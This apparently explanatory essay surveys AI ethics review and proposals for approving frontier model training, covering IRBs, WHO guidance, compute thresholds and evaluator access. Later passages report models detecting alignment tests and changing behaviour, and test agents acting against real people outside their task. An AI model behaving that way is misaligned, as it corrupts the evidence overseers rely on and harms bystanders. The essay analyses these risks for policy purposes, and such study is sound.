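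SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out that the measures contain no penalties of their own, so authorities have to use other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. This could work well against a company that trained on stolen medical records, which would probably have broken the personal information law anyway. The outcome is less clear for a company that used lawful data but never submitted its project to its committee. The 2023 measures list this as a violation, but they also leave the penalty to other laws and make companies primarily responsible for investigating their own breaches.

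The scheme also protects public order as the state understands it, though neither set of measures defines the term. A model that can influence millions of people deserves scrutiny in any country, because its owner could use it to spread lies before an election or a riot. But Chinese rules also require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A committee might therefore judge a chatbot dangerous for describing a banned political subject honestly, and approve one that refuses to discuss it. In its introduction to the 2025 draft, CSET says that one purpose of the reviews is to protect the social order led by the Communist Party.

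Outsiders raised concerns about Foresight, the face study and CommonPool after they had been approved. Chinese organisations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and report on them every year, and anyone may complain about a breach. But neither set of measures requires committees to publish their decisions, so outsiders often couldn't know that a company had broken a promise to its committee.

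## Proposals to reform committees or move review to other bodies

China now requires many companies to submit AI projects to an ethics committee. In most other countries, such changes are still proposals by experts, who disagree mainly about who should do the reviewing. Some would give existing committees more expertise and broader responsibilities. Others would move the work to the bodies that control health data, to reviewers who see the finished model, or to new boards. Some reformers think ethics review is already too burdensome and want less of it.

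### Widening the committees' remit

People who want oversight of AI in health research tend to turn to IRBs because the model is familiar, as Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues observe in *Governing AI-Driven Health Research*. The Ada Lovelace Institute also started from existing committees in its 2022 report, which named six problems and made eight recommendations. The table roughly matches the problems to the recommendations and shows how well evidence from other sources supports each problem.

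| Problem | Main recommendations | Is the problem real? |
|---|---|---|
| Committees lack time, training and expertise | Recruit from more disciplines and from affected groups; set up training hubs; pay for staff time and outside experts | Yes, interviews in Britain, Canada and Tanzania agree |
| The classic principles assume a researcher who deals with a subject | Write a "Belmont 2.0" | Yes, the legal texts show it |
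| Newer AI principles are unsettled and committees adopt them unevenly | Agree on standard guidance | Probably, since universities' forms differ widely |
| Projects with several sites or a company partner get conflicting reviews | Share knowledge between institutions | Yes for ordinary research, with little evidence on AI |
| Harm appears late and is hard for one committee to predict | Ask for statements on wider effects; review risky projects more than once; have funders and conferences reward such thinking | Partly, since some dangers are visible from the start |
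| Company committees are secretive | Explain how they decide; involve outsiders | Plausible, but secrecy makes it hard to study |

There is less evidence that the proposed remedies work than that the problems exist. Experts at a workshop thought the institute's six fictional applications were useful for training, but nobody has measured whether committee members who practise on them find more faults in real applications. Statements on wider effects have had mixed results, and seem to work best when a panel discusses them with the applicants, as in Stanford's Ethics and Society Review.

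Repeated review is the most promising of the eight ideas. The institute suggests one evaluation when a team collects its data and another when it publishes. For the kidney model, a committee could ask at the start whether the records cover small minorities, then review the project again when the team knows the error rate for each group. The team could still fix the model at that point, or the hospitals could decide not to use it. A second review would add work for committee members, who usually serve without pay.

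Ferretti and colleagues also want committees to review research on anonymised data and partnerships between public bodies and companies, and to apply the same procedure in the public and private sectors when the risks are similar. Under their proposals, a committee might also assess a study after it ends and decide whether the team may release the results. One of their cases is an NHS hospital trust's transfer of about 1.6 million patients' records to the AI company DeepMind in 2015, which no ethics committee reviewed. They describe the transfer as legal, but Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken the law. The case therefore supports better enforcement of existing rules at least as much as a wider remit for committees.

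The best objection to a wider remit is the workload. At UCCS, sending every exempt study to the full board would give it about thirty times as much work, not counting the projects that now never apply for review. Ferretti and colleagues do not ask for a full meeting on every project, but they accept that committees already have too many to review. They also see a problem with using outside experts, who often publish in the field and would be helping to set rules for their own work.

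### What the World Health Organization proposes

The most detailed international proposal is the World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). In its announcement on 21 September, WHO (2026) refers to recommendations for researchers, committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers, but the report itself offers only non-binding "considerations", which WHO calls a starting point.

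WHO gives no single answer on whether data science with AI needs a committee's review. Its example is a model trained to recognise breast cancer from stored mammograms. The team tests it on other stored images that a doctor has already diagnosed, so the researchers never deal with patients and may never see their names. India requires ethics review for such reuse of health data, while Switzerland and the United States do not if the data are anonymised or de-identified.

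WHO holds that a project can cause harm even if its data contain no names. Nobody can fully de-identify a voice recording or a genome, and the findings may still stigmatise a group. But WHO sees no need for a committee to review every study that uses machine learning for more sophisticated statistical analysis. It suggests that countries could sort projects into four levels of risk, as the EU's AI Act does for AI systems. Committees would review the top two levels, and the rest might get a quick check of their quality and social value.

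Someone has to assign the level before the review, which is hard to do well without already knowing much of what the review should find out. In China the developer makes this first judgement. WHO raises the possibility of an independent risk assessment, which would be an improvement but would need funding.

#### Why committees look too early

WHO argues that review before a project begins is too early for much AI research, because teams often think of new uses for a dataset halfway through, and faults such as bias may appear only near the end. Committees are supposed to monitor studies as they proceed, but often lack the resources.

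A case from New Zealand supports the argument. A university's ethics committee approved a project that used chest X-rays from a public health service. The researcher removed the patients' details and shared the images with scientists around the world under a data agreement. One of the later projects showed that a computer could match X-rays of the same person. Anyone with a named X-ray of one of these patients could therefore have identified that patient in the shared collection. The websites that hosted the images were then asked to take them down. The committee could hardly have predicted this method, but it might have asked what would happen if the de-identification failed.

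Other cases count against the argument. Reviewers could have identified the danger of the face study and the hospital algorithm's poor measure of need at an early review, because both were visible before training. The record therefore supports adding a later review but not dropping the early one.

#### Why companies may not submit

WHO gives several reasons why a company might not send its research to an independent committee. The company may not be used to outside review, or may worry about revealing trade secrets. The work may not count as research on humans, for instance if the company scraped the data from social media. Companies also work faster than most committees, and many prefer an internal panel or a commercial IRB that they pay.

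Company research can escape review by an ethics committee even when a university is involved. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook changed what some users saw in their news feeds to find out whether this affected their mood. Researchers from Cornell University took part, and Facebook said it had held an internal review. Cornell's IRB concluded that it had nothing to review, because the experiment had already been run and the university's researchers were only analysing existing data. The study did not use AI, but a company and a university could divide up a training project in the same way. WHO has no count of how much company research escapes review.

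#### What WHO asks of each party

WHO's main conclusion is that committees can't do all of this work, and that giving them a wider mandate might overwhelm them. It divides the job as follows:

| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Ethics committees | Include AI expertise and someone from an affected group; ask for assessments of risk, wider impact and data |
| Institutions that run them | Provide money, staff and training |
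| Researchers | Get training; test for errors and report bad results too; protect data labellers |
| Funders | Make applicants name the risks; require ethics training |
| Data access committees | Check that requests meet ethical standards |
| Journals | Use reviewers trained in AI ethics; ask for data or code |
| Regulators | Check that developers dealt with the risks a committee identified |
| Governments | Check that companies' committees are independent; enforce labour law for data labellers |

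Countries with little AI research could also set up a single national specialist committee or share one with their neighbours. This makes sense in places like Tanzania, where several committees wait for the same few outside experts.

WHO worries about overloading committees, yet suggests that they collect assessments of a project's fairness, carbon emissions and water use, all of which take time to read and expertise to judge. Dividing the work among eight parties also makes it easy for each to assume that another has asked the difficult questions. Foresight had passed through an ethics committee, data advisers and a project committee before anyone outside the programme asked whether it was really Covid-19 research.

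### Giving the job to data access committees

Data access committees are WHO's main candidate to review projects that an ethics committee does not. McKay, Williams and colleagues (2023) make the argument for them in *Artificial intelligence and medical research databases*. They say that nobody knows whether or when governments will reform ethics committees, but a team that wants de-identified records must already ask whoever holds them. A data access committee therefore sees the projects that an ethics committee misses. Its members usually understand the data better than ethics committee members do, and research by Shabani and colleagues suggests that many of these committees already flag or restrict culturally or politically controversial uses.

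McKay and colleagues distinguish "upstream" problems, which affect the people whose data is used, from "downstream" ones, which affect communities once someone uses the results. They think existing privacy rules protect fairly well against upstream harm. They want data access committees to concentrate on downstream harms, including bias and the chance that a company will turn public records into a product that patients cannot afford.

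The case histories support this proposal more strongly than most others. In NHS England's and Denmark's secure systems, the body that controlled the data could still act after approval, which few ethics committees can do in practice. New Zealand has gone further. According to WHO, a national group there reviews both requests to use public health data to build or test AI tools and proposals to introduce those tools in hospitals. Its members bring technical, legal, ethical, clinical, Māori, patient and other perspectives, and an internal laboratory can test a tool's accuracy and bias on the health service's own data.

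This group considered a model to predict whether a patient would die within six months, which is one of the conditions for an assisted death in New Zealand. The model seemed feasible and might have been accurate, but the group asked who would see the prediction and when, and whether doctors would come to rely on it without noticing. A review confined to privacy would have missed these questions. WHO does not report what the group decided.

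A data access committee exists partly to promote data sharing, so it may be reluctant to refuse. Critics of the European Health Data Space fear that its national bodies will allow reuse "almost by default", and that applicants will look for the most lenient authority. Some committees are also very small. McKay and colleagues describe research groups in which one or two people, perhaps the lead scientist and a junior colleague, decide who may use the group's data. These people could have an interest in the decision. McKay and colleagues suggest that funders could set up central committees for such groups, or that applicants could bring proof of an independent review.

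The other weakness is expertise, because someone can know a database well without knowing which communities a model might hurt. McKay and colleagues would add professional ethicists and members of the public. They argue that a committee that shares data for the public benefit should, in fairness, let the public help decide what counts as a benefit. They also argue that people who have lived with an illness or with discrimination may notice a danger to their community sooner than an engineer would. This is plausible, but public members helped to approve Foresight and did not prevent the dispute with GPs.

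A data access committee can't help when developers don't have to request the data. The images in CommonPool came from the open web, and a company that trains on its own users' conversations already has them. The proposal is good for health records, but it does almost nothing for most large language models.

### Reviewing the finished model

Samuel and Derrick (2019) propose adding a review after the research is finished, in *Defining ethical standards for the application of digital tools to population health*. They compare it to the approval of a new drug, which a company may not sell until a regulator has examined the evidence. They argue that most of the concern about AI in public health is about its effect on society, which reviewers can judge better when there is a model to test.

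The proposed scheme has two layers. Researchers would first put their algorithms, and the data where possible, in a national open repository so that others could test them and find mistakes. A committee of specialists, users and members of the public would then check the quality of the data and whether the team had validated the model properly, and could ask for more tests. Both universities and companies would take part.

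The Netherlands already had something similar for DNA tests that predict a suspect's appearance. Researchers published their validated methods and submitted them to parliament, and at the time Dutch police could use such tests only for hair and eye colour. So a country can make a new kind of prediction wait for approval, but it is much easier for a state to control its own police than everyone who might download a health model.

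The open repository is the weak part of the plan. If the team behind the mortality model uploads its parameters before the committee meets, insurers can copy them, and the model may reveal some of the records it was trained on. Samuel and Derrick accept that access to some data must be restricted. Access to models trained on sensitive records should be restricted too, and the committee should review them before release. The plan would then avoid the main failing of conference review, which often happens after the model is already online.

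Even so, one review at the end may not be enough. Samuel and Derrick cite Google Flu Trends as a warning. It estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season in the United States. Google launched it in 2008, so a committee that reviewed it then might well have approved it. Samuel and Derrick suggest that reviewers could give a provisional licence to a model whose performance may change, but admit that the details still need working out.

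They also concede that another committee would slow research down, and propose attaching the committee to an existing body such as Britain's medicines regulator. Regulators of medical devices already examine some AI tools. But a model that forecasts demand for hospital beds may fall outside their remit because it's not clearly a medical device. A review at the end of a project also comes too late to protect people whose data the team should not have used.

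### New boards for the people a model affects

Ferretti and colleagues considered a specialist "data review board", which would examine a project's technical features and its effects on society. They also gave the main arguments against it, which were that its work might overlap with that of the ordinary committee, that each body could blame the other for a mistake, and that the ordinary committee's purpose would be unclear once most research used large datasets. Some overlap seems likely, since *ESR* (2021) reports that Stanford's reviews raised matters an IRB would also cover, though they seldom strayed into scientific merit.

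Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas propose a more ambitious plan in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026). They argue that nobody can list the risks of a fast-moving technology in advance, and that medicine solved this problem with expert boards, which apply general principles and learn from earlier decisions. Their AI boards would protect an "object of research", meaning the communities a system affects, in the way IRBs protect a human subject. The EU's AI Act would keep its risk levels, but the boards would use their precedents instead of fixed lists to decide which level a system belongs in.

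For the mortality model in the insurance example, the board might start with three groups of affected people. The direct users are doctors, and later perhaps insurance staff. The people acted upon are patients whose care depends on a score and insurance applicants whose premiums depend on it. The third group is the wider population, because if every insurer adopted the model, someone with a bad score might not find affordable cover anywhere.

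It would then apply the three Belmont principles to all of these people. Respect for persons might mean telling applicants that a model has scored them and letting them challenge the result. For beneficence, the board would weigh better care for dying patients against the harm to people who lose their insurance. For justice, it would ask whether a public health programme should supply the records for a tool that makes insurance more expensive for sick people.

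The next step is to classify models by risk. The AI Act already lists the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk, but it classifies systems by their intended purpose and exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A university that publishes its model's parameters for other scientists might therefore have no obligations under the act. A board could set its own classes without a new law. It could rule that any model that predicts death from national records is high-risk unless the team keeps control of it. The board would probably treat a later proposal to predict dementia from the same records the same way, because insurers would want that model too. It could put a model that predicts missed appointments in a lower class.

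The plan addresses harm to people outside the data better than any of the others, but it relies on a generous view of how review boards have performed. The abstract credits the existing system with accommodating CRISPR, a gene-editing method that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Yet in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and investigators later found that he had forged his ethics approval.

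Precedent also requires boards to publish reasons and to follow one another's decisions. Ferretti and colleagues report that ethics committees rarely disclose how they decide, and the 43 veterans' hospital IRBs reached four different outcomes on one study. New boards could be more open and could have an appeal body to settle disagreements, as courts do. Without these changes, developers would have less certainty than under the AI Act's lists, and a poor early decision might bind later boards.

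### The view that review is already too heavy

All these plans would add work, and some critics think there is too much already. The American law professor Carl Schneider argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the IRB system does more harm than good, because it delays or prevents research that would save lives and there is no proof that it protects people.

The critics have a strong example in the more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, that adopted a short checklist of ordinary precautions, such as hand washing, for inserting catheters. Infections fell sharply, but in 2007 OHRP decided that the project was research on human subjects and should have had fuller IRB review. The hospitals stopped collecting data until the office relented the following year. A hospital that uses a simple model to improve its own care could face a similar obstacle if reformers made the rules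 for AI too broad.

There is also good evidence that separate review at each site wastes time. In the veterans' hospital study, researchers spent about 4,680 staff hours on IRB procedures over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours for each of the 43 sites. A single review for all the sites would have saved more than three-quarters of that time, even if it had taken ten times as long as the average site's review. But a single board's mistake would apply at every site, and the board in charge might have been the one that exempted the study.

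In 2026, pressure for reform in Washington came mainly from concerns about clinical trials. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes Operation TrialBlazer, an HHS programme that includes changes to the FDA's protections for human subjects. In June, the HHS inspector general asked for views on whether to relax the anti-kickback rules on payments to trial participants. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that Congress was considering proposals to cut paperwork and keep early trials in the United States. HHS had already found in 2010 that more than half of clinical trial sites were abroad.

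The research ethics profession responded with its own plans. PRIM&R's *Federal Public Policy Briefings* lists a 28 September session on proposals to strengthen and reform the IRB system. *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026), from CTTI, a body that works to improve clinical trials, announced a paper on whether more FDA-regulated trials should use a single IRB.

Committees may also save time by using AI themselves. WHO cites a test in which four language models gave suitable advice on consent but were worse at identifying risks to participants. Current models are much more capable, so that result may already be out of date. It is harder to dismiss WHO's other worry, that researchers can run their applications through the same models and remove any wording that would alarm a committee, without changing the project.

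The complaint that review is burdensome is well supported for trials and multi-site studies. It applies less well to training projects, many of which get a brief check or none. A government could therefore cut duplicate reviews of trials and use some of the time saved to examine the few projects that train on millions of people's records. Operation TrialBlazer is about cutting duplicate reviews. HHS could address the review of large training projects in its planned revision of the Common Rule.

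## What this implies for deciding whether frontier training may go ahead

No ethics committee appears to have published a decision on frontier training, the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside China, where a company's own committee may have to approve the plan, developers do not seem to need anyone's permission to begin. Committees' work on hospital records and web pictures can therefore help only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest on harm. Badly protected hospital records can harm the patients they describe. Lawmakers who write about frontier models worry that someone will use one to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that a model will evade its developer's control. Most of the people at risk would be at risk even if the model were not trained on their data. On the wide reading of the Common Rule, an IRB would have to ignore nearly all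 of this danger.

### Reach: computing power in place of the human subject

The Common Rule applies only if a project involves a human subject. Laws on frontier AI need a trigger too, and the usual one is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. For a language model, engineers estimate this number as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

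The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is ten times higher in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). So the example would exceed the threshold in Europe but not in California or New York. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before training. In Europe, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents.

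Like the "human subject" test, a compute threshold has the advantage that it can be applied before the work starts. A company has to reserve its chips well in advance, so it knows roughly how much computing it will use long before it knows what the model will be able to do. But both tests can miss what they are meant to catch when the assumptions behind them become outdated. SACHRP complained that identifiability suited a time when researchers analysed each dataset by itself. A compute threshold depends on more capable models needing far more computing, which is no longer reliably the case.

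Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number. His colleague Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), added that a 10²⁶ threshold by itself had failed to cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

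There may be exceptions. A reader commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. But better methods will make the problem worse. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below even the European threshold in three.

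Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish expects it to cover more models from Anthropic than from most of its rivals. Another option is to limit the total computing a company uses to make AI more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define this kind of work. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to escape it, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters. The crowdworker studies that researchers split in two show why relabelling is a concern.

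Regulators of frontier training have two advantages over research ethics committees. An IRB cannot declare that a project involves human subjects just because it looks dangerous, whereas the European Commission can use other grounds, such as the number of users, to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Frontier developers are also few, so a law could identify them by size and require each to submit every important training run, which would be unworkable for the thousands of small data projects at universities.

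### Competence and timing: what reviewers can know before the run

Developers can predict some things about a large model from small ones. They train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve such as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss the finished model will have on new text. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the small runs. The predicted loss falls as the model gets bigger or is trained on more text. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

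A predicted loss is of little use to a committee, however, because it does not show whether the model can help a novice grow a virus. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. By Kaplan's figures, which 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902. But o3 was more capable, scoring 149 against 137 on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks, so a committee that limited loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

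Reviewers can examine other facts before a run, including how well the company protects the parameters from theft, how it will contain a model that misbehaves, what it will filter out of the data, which tests it will run and when, and which results would make it stop. They can also look at the company's previous model, much as a committee for a drug trial looks at what happened to volunteers on a smaller dose. The previous model is a reasonably good guide when the next one is a modest step up built with the same methods, but a poor guide when the methods change.

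In reinforcement learning, a badly chosen reward teaches the model the wrong thing, much as using past spending to measure illness misled the hospital algorithm. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and rewards, and Kaplan acknowledges that intensive training can magnify a fault in a single one. No committee could read them all, but it could ask who checks them, how, and what happened the last time someone found a fault.

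Testing the finished model gives better evidence, but that evidence is still limited. The evaluation group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could barely put an upper limit on its ability. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure as they improved.

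A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this finding and concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI has also reported that its newer models often notice tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

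A model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, so a reviewer has to treat a pass as weaker evidence of safety. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, a test catches 90% of unsafe models, and every safe model passes. Then 910 models pass and 10 of them are unsafe, or about 1%. If half of the unsafe models detect the test and behave safely until it ends, 955 models pass and 55 of them are unsafe, or nearly 6%. This problem has no equivalent in drug trials, where volunteers may behave differently when a doctor is watching but the drug acts the same way.

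Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes and says most testing could resume by 1 October. The harm occurred before any decision about release, so a review that began at release would have come too late to prevent it.

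Few ethics committees could run or interpret such tests. AISI and METR can, but few people have these skills, and many of them work or have worked for the developers.

### Authority: who can say no

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Shelving the model must have been expensive, and it shows that an internal review can have real authority. But OpenAI was deciding only whether to release the model. It had already trained it, so the risks of keeping a model inside a company, such as theft or misuse by staff, remained.

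Anthropic's decision two months later was closer to what an ethics committee does, because it came before the work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that Anthropic wanted better parameter security and better alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

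According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which model abilities would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, and link test results to decisions about development or deployment. These frameworks resemble the stopping rules of a drug trial, which specify beforehand what result would end the trial, except that the company that wrote the framework also interprets it and can rewrite it.

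Two proposals in Washington would give outsiders a role. The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and other House members introduced on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists duties that grow with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one congressman also wanted rules on containment after the Hugging Face incident.

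The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety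 first' approach*, 2026).

What happens when nobody reaches a decision is as important as who makes it:

| Arrangement | What it controls | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule, for research that is not exempt | Start of the study | IRB | The study cannot start |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | The company | The company may release |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Start of pretraining | The company | The company may train |
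| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use | A federal court | The company may release |
| FRONTIER Act, from its sponsors' summary | Audits and reports, with no approval step listed | Developers and independent auditors | The company may train |

An IRB can refuse a study because the applicant has not shown that the risks are reasonable, but under Anthropic's draft the government would have to show that a model's risks are unreasonable. It could rarely do so before training, because a model that does not yet exist seldom poses an imminent danger. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. This is slightly unfair, because the government has to prove that harm to get an order. Still, the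 draft has some of the Common Rule's imbalance between benefits and harms.

There is a respectable argument for a court. A government that could stop any model at will might use that power against companies it disliked, and a judge independent of the department offers some protection. Hashim himself traces the draft to Anthropic's treatment by what he calls a capricious executive branch. He also considers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act's. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to the critics from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the company's ideas on slowing development were too new to put into legal language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite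 part of the draft.

### Independence and follow-up: METR at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the nearest thing so far to an outside review of frontier development. Anthropic issued a risk report in February 2026, and in May METR (2026) published a review of the section on the danger that AI might take over AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. For example, it found that a survey of how staff used the models gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. The report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

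METR went further in November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR used it to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI that helped with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

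METR's review of Anthropic was much more competent than ordinary ethics review. IRBs mostly read what applicants send them, whereas METR looked at Anthropic's own data and publicly disagreed with the company. But METR could not have stopped a training run, and it needs Anthropic's permission to do another review.

Anthropic's reason for the redaction is sensible, since publishing a document that explains how AI speeds up research might speed up everybody's research. But readers have to take METR's central estimate largely on trust, because outsiders who might challenge it, as GPs challenged Foresight, lack most of the important evidence. One answer is to give a regulator the full text and the public a summary, with a note of what the redactions cover and whether METR agrees with them. This would protect the secrets without letting the developer alone decide who sees the evidence.

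METR's estimate also affects how often reviews should happen. If models improve twice as fast, a yearly review has to cover as much change as two years used to bring. Much of that change happens in unreleased models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had unreleased models in August, September and November 2026, and that the November model was already its strongest in internal use. That model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best released model. A regulator who reviewed only released models would not yet have seen it.

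Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several outside organisations to work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that AI performs. An ethics committee that gets one report a year has no comparable access or means of monitoring.

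Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commercial IRBs are already paid by the companies they review. If a public body collected a levy from developers and used it to pay evaluators, developers would no longer pay them directly.

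### Dual-use biology, where reviewers do weigh misuse

For more than a decade, American biologists have worked under rules that make reviewers ask how dual-use research, whose results could serve both good and harmful ends, might be misused. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, then changed its mind after the teams revised their papers, and both appeared in 2012. The argument began only after the scientists had finished the work, as often happens at NeurIPS.

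The government responded with rules that apply earlier. Under the May 2024 version, federally funded researchers check whether their work involves a listed pathogen or toxin and could reasonably lead to a listed result, such as making the pathogen more harmful or resistant to treatment. If so, a committee at their institution reviews the work and helps write a plan to reduce the risk, which the funding agency must approve. Work that could create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen needs a further review by the federal department that funds it.

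An executive order of 5 May 2025 then required the White House science office to replace this policy within 120 days, and stopped federal funding for some of the most dangerous work in the meantime. The office missed the deadline, and the field still had no settled rules at the start of 2026.

There is little evidence about how well these rules work. Under an earlier framework, from 2017, the health department reviewed only a handful of projects in five years, and it kept the reviewers' names and most of their reasoning secret. In January 2023, the government's advisers concluded that the framework's definitions were too narrow. Projects have also fallen outside the rules because of who funded them. In 2022, Boston University scientists made a hybrid coronavirus with the approval of local biosafety bodies. The federal institute that had funded some of the team's research complained that nobody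 had told it beforehand, and the university replied that it had not needed to. Nobody can show that the rules prevented an attack, though this would be hard to show even if they had.

One concern is that committee members will block studies whose consequences they dislike. The biology rules reduce this risk by naming particular agents and results, and a committee for frontier training could likewise consider only a few catastrophic abilities. The biology rules are a weaker precedent for which projects a committee could cover, because they mostly apply to federally funded research and frontier training is mostly private. Detection is also different, because a biologist usually knows which pathogen they have, while a developer may discover a model's dangerous ability only by testing for it.

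### The case for a committee that must approve training

A finished model is hard to contain because a company cannot recall its parameters once they are stolen, just as nobody could recall the two million downloads of the CommonPool dataset. A committee that acts before training deals with this risk before there is a trained model to steal.

Requiring approval before training also covers the months when a company uses a model privately. AISI's incident shows that agents can harm real people during tests, and Anthropic's unreleased models show that the most capable system may be unknown to the public. Rules on release leave the developer to oversee itself during this period, when it has already spent a great deal of money and has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous test results favorably.

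Workload is hardly an objection to reviewing frontier training runs, though it is the best objection to reviewing every university data project. There may be a few dozen frontier runs a year. Even if a full-time panel spent several weeks on each, the review would cost a tiny fraction of what the training does.

Some people think this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very low. On his view, a committee that approved most training runs would be making a mistake, even if it examined each one carefully.

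### The case against, and some replies

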